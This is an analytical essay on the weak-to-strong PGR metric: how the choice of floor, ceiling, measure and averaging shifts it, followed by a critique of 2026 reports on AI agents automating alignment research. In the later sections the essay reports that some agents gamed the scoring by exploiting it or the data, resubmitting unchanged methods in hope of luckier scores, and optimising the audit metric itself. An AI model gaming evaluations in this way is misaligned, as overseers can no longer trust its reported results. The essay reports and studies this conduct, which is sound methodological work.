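Shi and colleagues skipped the usual first step of training the supervisor on correct labels and used small chat models as released. Using such models is convenient, and they are perhaps closer to a person who knows a subject in general but has had no training in the task. But this choice changes what PGR measures, because the ceiling model has been trained on the task and the model that sets the floor has not. Part of the gap between their scores therefore comes from that training rather than from size.

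The gap between floor and ceiling also depends on how researchers prompt the supervisor. On school maths, the weak model used by Shi and colleagues scored 74.8% when it reasoned step by step and 14.6% when it had to answer immediately. The ceiling fell from 80.4% to 30.9%, so the gap grew from under 6 points to over 16 with the same pair of models.

Training the supervisor on different data from the student also widens the gap. Jeon and colleagues did this to imitate a human expert who has to label unfamiliar material. Their supervisor, AlexNet, had been trained on ordinary photographs, while the ceiling model was trained on distorted ones.

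| Photographs | Floor | Ceiling | Student's gain over supervisor | PGR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unaltered | 56.3% | 64.0% | 5.7 points | 74% |
| Changed colour saturation | 45.7% | 59.7% | 6.2 points | 44% |
| Changed brightness | 42.7% | 58.6% | 6.3 points | 40% |
| Specks of random noise | 4.2% | 37.1% | −0.6 points | −2% |

Jeon and colleagues conclude that weak supervision works much less well on unfamiliar data. This is clearly true in the bottom row, where the student gained nothing. In the middle rows, the student improved on its supervisor by slightly more than it did on unaltered photographs, but PGR fell because the supervisor was further behind the ceiling. Whether this counts as worse generalisation depends on whether one cares about the improvement or about how much remains to be gained.

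With several supervisors, researchers also have to decide which floor to use. *Bayesian WeakS-to-Strong from Text Classification to Generation* calculates a PGR against each supervisor and averages them. Suppose three supervisors score 60%, 66% and 72%, their combined labels are 74% accurate, the student scores 80% and the ceiling is 90%. The three PGRs are 0.67, 0.58 and 0.44, which average 0.56. If the floor is instead the accuracy of the combined labels, which the student learned from, PGR is 0.38. The average counts the gain from combining the supervisors as part of the student's improvement.

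The strong model's own score before training is another possible floor. If that score is 72%, as in the earlier example of a student that training made worse, PGR is (70 − 72) / (80 − 72), or −0.25, instead of 0.5. In the chess experiments by Burns and colleagues, some students with very weak supervisors also did worse than the same model without fine-tuning, which had already seen many chess games in pretraining.

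### Whether the ceiling had the same advantages

Burns and colleagues describe the ceiling as intuitively "everything the strong model knows". The further a ceiling model falls short of that, because it was trained on too few examples or with poor settings, the higher the PGR of any student that has beaten its supervisor.

The number of training examples can change PGR a lot. Guo and Yang asked the supervisor several versions of each question, with the answer options in a different order, and kept the questions it answered most consistently. They then trained the student either on all versions of those questions or on a sample no larger than the original dataset. On MMLU exam questions, with Llama 2 13B as the student, PGR was 0.40 with the sample and 0.91 with the full set. The ceiling model had trained only on the original questions, so some of the 0.91 may come from seeing the options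 reordered, which would probably have helped the ceiling model too. But with Mistral 7B as the student, the extra versions lowered PGR from 0.56 to 0.28.

Using the same training settings for the student and the ceiling doesn't guarantee that they are equally well tuned either. Le and colleagues trained their models for three epochs at one learning rate, and the naive student beat the ceiling in five of the 12 settings. Perhaps three epochs was too long for the ceiling, which learned from human preferences that contain mistakes, while the supervisor's probabilities gave the student a smoother target. Researchers can tune the ceiling properly because it is allowed to use correct labels, including to decide when to stop training. If a new method also helps a model trained on correct labels, they should apply it to the ceiling too, as Burns and colleagues did with their extra pretraining on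 chatbot replies.

Even a well-tuned ceiling can be too low if the strong model performs better when prompted than when fine-tuned. This is a real possibility, given how well five-example prompts worked for the largest GPT-4 models. If a prompt reached 84% in the main example and fine-tuning only 80%, the higher score would be the better estimate of the model's ability, and PGR would be 10/24, or 0.42.

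The ceiling also determines how much of a shortfall researchers attribute to weak supervision. Le and colleagues tested their reward models on datasets other than the training dataset. The naive student scored an average of 6.4 points below a strong model trained on correct labels from the test dataset, but only 1.2 points below one trained on correct labels from the student's own dataset. Most of the shortfall therefore came from moving to new data and would have remained even if the student's labels had been perfect. Researchers who calculated PGR with the higher ceiling would attribute the whole shortfall to the weak supervisor.

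### Accuracy, AUC and average error

PGR doesn't change when all three scores are multiplied by the same nonzero constant or have the same constant added to them. It is therefore the same whether researchers use accuracy or the error rate (100% minus accuracy), and it stays the same after the usual correction for guessing. Other changes of measure can alter it a lot.

EleutherAI's replication used AUC, which measures only how well a model ranks statements, whereas accuracy also depends on where the model draws the line between true and false. In this invented example, the supervisor ranks statements fairly well but calls too many of them true:

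| | Floor | Student | Ceiling | PGR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 60% | 75% | 80% | 0.75 |
| AUC | 0.80 | 0.84 | 0.90 | 0.40 |

Most of the student's gain in accuracy comes from a better decision threshold, and its ranking of examples improved much less. The same student could therefore have a PGR of 0.75 when measured by accuracy and 0.40 when measured by ranking.

Theoretical papers often use neither measure. Dong and colleagues define PGR in terms of excess risk, the average error beyond the unavoidable minimum. If the supervisor's average squared error is 4, the student's is 1 and the ceiling's is 0, PGR is 0.75. Taking square roots to express the errors in the original units gives 2, 1 and 0, so PGR is 0.5. Both are valid, but a theorem about one doesn't establish the value of the other.

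### Three ways to average

Most papers cover several tasks and summarise the results in one number. They can average the PGRs, take their median, or divide the average gain by the average gap. Burns and colleagues used the median for their language tasks. Calculating all three summaries from Le and colleagues' scores in 12 settings shows that the choice can change which method ranks first.

| | Naive fine-tuning | Confidence loss |
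|---|---|---|
| Mean PGR | 141% | 196% |
| Median PGR | 86% | 24% |
| Average gain divided by average gap | 54% | 29% |
| Average gain over the supervisor | 1.2 points | 0.65 points |

The confidence loss has the higher mean, but naive fine-tuning does better on every other row. Each method had the higher PGR in six settings. The confidence loss has the higher mean because of two settings where the gaps were 0.08 and 0.26 points. Without them, the means are 49% for naive fine-tuning and 15% for the confidence loss.

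The median is much less sensitive to such accidents, but it doesn't reflect how large the gains were. For example, on three tasks with gaps of 20, 4 and 4 points, method A might gain 16, 1 and 1 points, and method B might gain 8, 2 and 2.

| | Method A | Method B |
|---|---|---|
| PGR on each task | 0.80, 0.25, 0.25 | 0.40, 0.50, 0.50 |
| Mean PGR | 0.43 | 0.47 |
| Median PGR | 0.25 | 0.50 |
| Average gain divided by average gap | 0.64 | 0.43 |

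Here the median and the mean PGR rank the same method higher, and the ratio of averages ranks the other one higher. The ratio of averages weights each task in proportion to its gap, so it is the steadiest of the three when some gaps are tiny, but a single task with a large gap can dominate it. The median suits a reader who wants to know what happens on a typical task, if most of the gaps are large enough to measure. A plain mean of PGRs is hard to defend unless every gap is large enough to measure.

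Repeated training runs raise the same issue on a smaller scale. Le and colleagues averaged the accuracies from three runs before calculating PGR, so one run with an unusually small gap couldn't dominate the score.

### What to print beside PGR

PGR is still useful because it measures how much of the possible improvement a student achieved, which raw gains don't. On a set of science questions, Shi and colleagues used one supervisor, which scored 83.8%, to train two students by the conventional method. The larger student gained 4.8 points and the smaller one 3.5, but their ceilings were 93.5% and 90.0%, so the larger student recovered 49% of its gap and the smaller one 56%. PGR also helps compare an easy task, on which a student could gain at most six points, with a hard one that leaves room for thirty.

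To judge such a comparison, a reader needs the floor, student and ceiling scores, their standard errors, and the size of the gap between floor and ceiling. The reader can then recalculate PGR with a different floor or ceiling, or see that the gap is too small for the ratio to mean much. *Weak-to-Strong Reasoning* (2024) gives the formula for PGR but reports accuracy instead, on the grounds that accuracy gives a more detailed picture. Le and colleagues report PGR next to the student's gain in points and warn that the ratio becomes extreme when the gap is small.

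Raw scores also make mistakes easier to find. For photographs with artificial fog, Jeon and colleagues list a supervisor at 13.92%, a naive student at 14.04% and a PGR of −2.75%. The PGR can't be negative if the student beats its supervisor, because the ceiling is 47.64%. The student's accuracy may be a typo for 13.04%, which would give a PGR close to the printed one. If 14.04% is correct, the PGR should be about +0.4%, and the student did worse than its supervisor on 10 of the 19 distortions rather than 11.

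## A 2026 test case: from 0.23 to 0.97

In April 2026, Anthropic reported that nine AI agents had found a weak-to-strong method with a PGR of 0.97. Two of its researchers had reached 0.23 on the same task. Wen and colleagues give the technical details in *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, and Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026) is a shorter account for general readers. The gain was very different on other tasks, and it disappeared in a trial on a commercial model.

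### The tasks and the baselines

The weak supervisor was Qwen1.5-0.5B-Chat and the strong student was Qwen3-4B-Base, open models with about 0.5 and 4 billion parameters. Wen and colleagues chose this pair because the gap between the models was large, the supervisor did better than chance, and each training run took less than two hours. All three tasks ask for a choice between two answers:

| Task | Training and familiar test questions | Unfamiliar test questions |
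|---|---|---|
| Which chatbot reply is better? | HelpSteer2 and HelpSteer3 | RM-Bench and RewardBench 2 |
| Is this maths solution correct? | DAPO-Math-17K | AIME competition problems, 2024 and 2025 |
| Is this program correct? | Easy to medium problems from TACO | Medium-hard to very hard problems from TACO |

The researchers ran five baselines:

- Naive training on all the weak labels.
- Training only on the labels about which the supervisor was confident.
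- Unsupervised elicitation, starting from the strong model's own zero-shot answers.
- Critic training, which uses reinforcement learning to teach the strong model to write critiques that help the supervisor judge.
- Zero-shot prompting, with a prompt that Anthropic had already optimised for its own base models.

Most of the baselines had a PGR of only about 0.2. Two researchers spent seven days tuning the first four, and their best PGR on the chat task was 0.23.

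Nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6 then took over. Each could write code, train models, read the others' findings and submit predictions for scoring. They searched only on the chat task, because the researchers were reserving the maths and code tasks to test whether the methods transferred. After five more days and 800 cumulative hours, their best method reached 0.97. The search cost about $18,000 in computing and model fees.

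### What the 0.23 controls for

The researchers reached 0.23 by tuning four existing methods for a week. That score is a better control than an untuned baseline, but a poor estimate of what researchers could achieve in a search like the agents', which allowed them to invent new methods. The agents also started with the researchers' code for the baselines.

The agents also spent more time on the search. If the two researchers worked eight hours a day, they spent 112 hours on the task, about a seventh of the agents' total. The average of 89 hours per agent understates the difference, because the agents worked in parallel and could build on each other's results.

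The costs were closer. Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) paid outside researchers $150 an hour in an August follow-up, *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*. At that rate, 112 hours would cost $16,800, slightly less than the agents cost. The $16,800 leaves out the researchers' computing, and the agents' cost leaves out the human work of building their environment.

The LessWrong post *Takes on automating alignment* suggests that people could have beaten the agents if they had run as many experiments. Nobody has tested this. Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, describe the result more cautiously, as an improvement over "a bounded human comparison".

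A cheaper control, requiring no more researchers, would be a program that searches the settings of the four existing methods, using as many training runs and scored submissions as the agents had. If it reached 0.6, about half of the agents' lead would come from search effort. If it stayed near 0.25, most of the lead would come from the new ideas.

One of the agents' simpler methods gives a reason to run this control. It trains the student for two epochs on the half of the examples the supervisor is most confident about, then for three epochs on all of them at half the learning rate. This is close to running two of the baselines one after the other, yet the method's PGR was 0.68. The order of the examples may matter a lot, but the baselines may also have needed different settings, and the 0.68 may be partly luck. Training each of the two baselines for five epochs would help distinguish these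 explanations.

The researchers also helped the agents by giving each one a different starting direction, such as combining weak-to-strong supervision with unsupervised elicitation. Clark (2026), in *Import AI 454*, quotes the researchers as calling these directions "very ambiguous and short". A second team of nine agents without assigned directions soon settled on similar ideas and reached almost three times the human baseline, or a little under 0.69. The directions therefore seem to account for at least 0.28 of the first team's 0.74 lead, although this compares only one team of each kind.

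### Unlimited scoring on the test set

The agents could submit predictions for the test questions as often as they liked, and they saw the PGR each time. Wen and colleagues acknowledge that this essentially turned the test set into a validation set, which researchers use to choose between methods. Including unfamiliar questions did not solve the problem, because the agents received scores on those too.

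Choosing the highest of many noisy scores inflates the result. Suppose 100 methods all have a true PGR of 0.80, and each measured score has an independent random error with a standard deviation of 0.05. The highest of the 100 scores would be about 0.93 on average.

Luck of this kind can't explain most of the agents' gain. For the best of 100 methods to reach 0.97 by chance when all of them are really at 0.23, the standard deviation of their scores would have to be about 0.3. That is more than three times the standard error calculated earlier for 1,000 questions and a 20-point gap. But repeated scoring could easily raise the best result from 0.87 to 0.97.

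The calculation assumes independent attempts, which the agents' attempts were not. In an extreme case, an agent trained models with many random seeds, kept the one with the best test score and used it to train the next generation. Each round could then add to the chance gains from the previous round. Some entries exploited the scoring or the data instead of solving the task, and Anthropic says it detected and disqualified them.

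The two researchers may also have used test scores to choose their settings, which would slightly inflate the 0.23, but they presumably made far fewer attempts. The simplest fix would be to score the winning method and the best baseline once each, on new chat questions that neither side had used.

### A method that averages sixteen models

One of the discovered methods had a PGR of 0.93. It works as follows:

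1. Show the strong model each pair of replies in both orders. Search its internal activations for a signal that consistently favours the same reply, whichever comes first. The weak labels are needed only to settle which end of the signal means "better".
2. Compare this signal with the weak labels. Give the most weight to examples on which the two agree confidently, and very little to those on which they disagree.
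3. Sample training examples according to these weights, and train the strong model on their weak labels for one pass.
4. Try small random changes to the trained parameters. Move towards the changes that make the model's preferences more confident and more consistent between the two orders. This step uses no labels.
5. Repeat everything with 16 random seeds. Average each model's answers over both orders, then combine the 16 models, leaving out the most extreme answers.

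The last step could help almost any method. Averaging over both orders removes a model's tendency to prefer whichever reply comes first, and combining models cancels some of their random errors. A fair baseline would therefore be 16 naive students combined in the same way, and the ceiling should also come from 16 models combined this way.

In this invented example, the gap between floor and ceiling is 20 points, and the last step adds two points to any model that doesn't already use it.

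| | As reported | Baseline also averaged | Baseline and ceiling also averaged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline PGR | 0.23 | 0.33 | 0.30 |
| Discovered method's PGR | 0.93 | 0.93 | 0.85 |
| Difference | 0.70 | 0.60 | 0.55 |

The real effect could be larger or smaller. Averaging probably wouldn't close most of the gap, because 16 students trained on the same weak labels will share many of the supervisor's mistakes, and averaging can't remove a mistake they all make. Four other methods that Wen and colleagues describe use a single model for their final answers and still scored between 0.62 and 0.78. Averaging more plausibly explains part of the step from 0.78 to 0.93.

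It is also unclear how much this method needs the weak supervisor. Two of its steps rely mainly on the strong model's own ability to tell which reply is better. Wen and colleagues deliberately allowed this, considering methods that draw out the strong model's abilities "with or without leveraging generalization". A useful control would replace the weak labels with the signal from the first step, use a few correct labels to determine which direction of that signal indicates the better reply, and leave the rest of the method unchanged.

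### New tasks and a production model

The researchers next applied two of the methods to maths and code. They could adjust the settings for each task, but not add or remove parts of a method. Anthropic calls the two methods the highest-performing, while Wen and colleagues call them two representative ideas, one of which was the best.

| | Chat | Maths | Code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best method | 0.97 | 0.94 | 0.47 |
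| Second method | | 0.75 | Below zero |

The 0.94 result is the strongest evidence that the best method did more than fit the chat test set. If test scores guided the new settings, the transfer results are somewhat inflated too, but the method came from a different task. The code result, 0.47, is weaker. Anthropic says it was double the human baseline, which puts its lead over that baseline at about 0.24, a third of the lead on chat.

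The second method made the student worse than its supervisor on code. Wen and colleagues explain that the method relies heavily on the strong model's zero-shot predictions, which were much less accurate on code than on maths.

The researchers ran a trial on Claude Sonnet 4 with Anthropic's production training system and a dataset of preferences between chat replies. The best configuration they tried gained 0.5 points on a held-out evaluation, which was within the noise. This gain isn't measured in PGR, so it can't be compared directly with 0.97.

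The two accounts differ on which method this trial used. Anthropic says it was the agents' "most effective method", and The Decoder's *Claude beat human researchers on an alignment task* repeats this. Wen and colleagues say it was "one of" the top-performing ideas, with a PGR of 0.78 on chat. That method estimates how likely each weak label is to be wrong, combines this estimate with the strong model's own preference, and trains the student on the corrected labels. Their technical account is probably more reliable because they name the method and explain how it failed. If they are right, the trial did not test the 0.97 method.

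According to Wen and colleagues, the base model's preferences between the production replies were too weak to correct the labels. They suspect they failed to draw out what the model knew, since they asked only for an immediate choice between A and B. They neither let the model reason first nor compared the probabilities it assigned to longer continuations. Their explanation is plausible and fits the failure on code, where a method also depended on poor zero-shot answers. But the trial changed the model, the data and the training system at once, so its result can't show which change mattered. Running the same method with a larger student on the original chat data would have been a useful intermediate test.

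### The August follow-up

No independent replication seems to have appeared by early December 2026. Anthropic's follow-up, by Chen and colleagues, used a different problem but improved several of the controls. Teams of agents based on Claude Opus 4.8 looked for ways to train small open models out of ten kinds of misbehaviour, such as deception and giving in to a user's mistaken beliefs. Their score was the share of the gap they closed between the untrained model's result and a perfect one, so the ceiling didn't depend on how well anyone had trained a comparison model.

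For each problem, the agents optimised their methods on three to five benchmarks. The researchers kept another benchmark hidden from the agents, used it to choose among the leading methods, and then tested their choice with Petri, an automated audit designed to provoke misbehaviour in conversation. Nobody had used Petri to select these methods, so it was a cleaner test than the one in April. The chosen methods beat the untrained models in almost every comparison. Searching on only one benchmark did not produce a method that generalised, which is a reason for caution about April's single-task search.

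The comparison with humans was again unequal. Twenty-eight researchers had up to eight hours each to propose a method and could not revise it after seeing a score. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven problems for which people submitted ideas, after an average of 6.4 hours. Chen and colleagues say this is not a direct comparison, and that taking the best of roughly 150 noisy scores favours the agents. The abstract of the retitled version, *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, now describes the human methods as "one-shot".

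On deception, Anthropic reports the agents closed 85% of the gap on average and people closed 20%. But the first figure averages the best method from each run, while the second averages the ideas of all six researchers. Anthropic also says the agents' best method did 20% better than the best human idea, which implies that the best human idea closed about 70% of the gap. Comparing the best results on each side cuts the agents' lead from 65 percentage points to about 14.

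The agents took 9.7 hours to overtake that human idea. They scored 163 methods in at most 48 hours, so at a steady pace they had tried at least 32 by the 9.7-hour mark. They were probably still behind after six attempts, the number that people made.

Chen and colleagues compared 30 runs that started from a researcher's idea with 30 that did not, and this time found no clear difference in the results. Their test was larger than the one in April, but it used specific ideas instead of vague directions, so both findings may be right.

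Repeated scoring remained a problem. Chen and colleagues flagged 39 of 1,601 methods for cheating, and 26 of those were unchanged methods that an agent had resubmitted hoping for a luckier score. *Automated alignment runs are hard to study* reports the same behaviour in Arcadia Impact's own experiments, where an agent decided the held-out score was mostly noise and then submitted more than ten near-duplicates in a row.

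In another production trial in the follow-up, Claude Sonnet 5 searched for training data to improve an early version of Claude Opus 4.8, working directly on that model instead of transferring a method from a smaller one. After more than 50 attempts in about 60 hours, its best solution closed 65% of the safety gap, compared with 72% for the released Opus 4.8. But the agent was optimising the Petri score itself, so Petri could no longer serve as an independent test.
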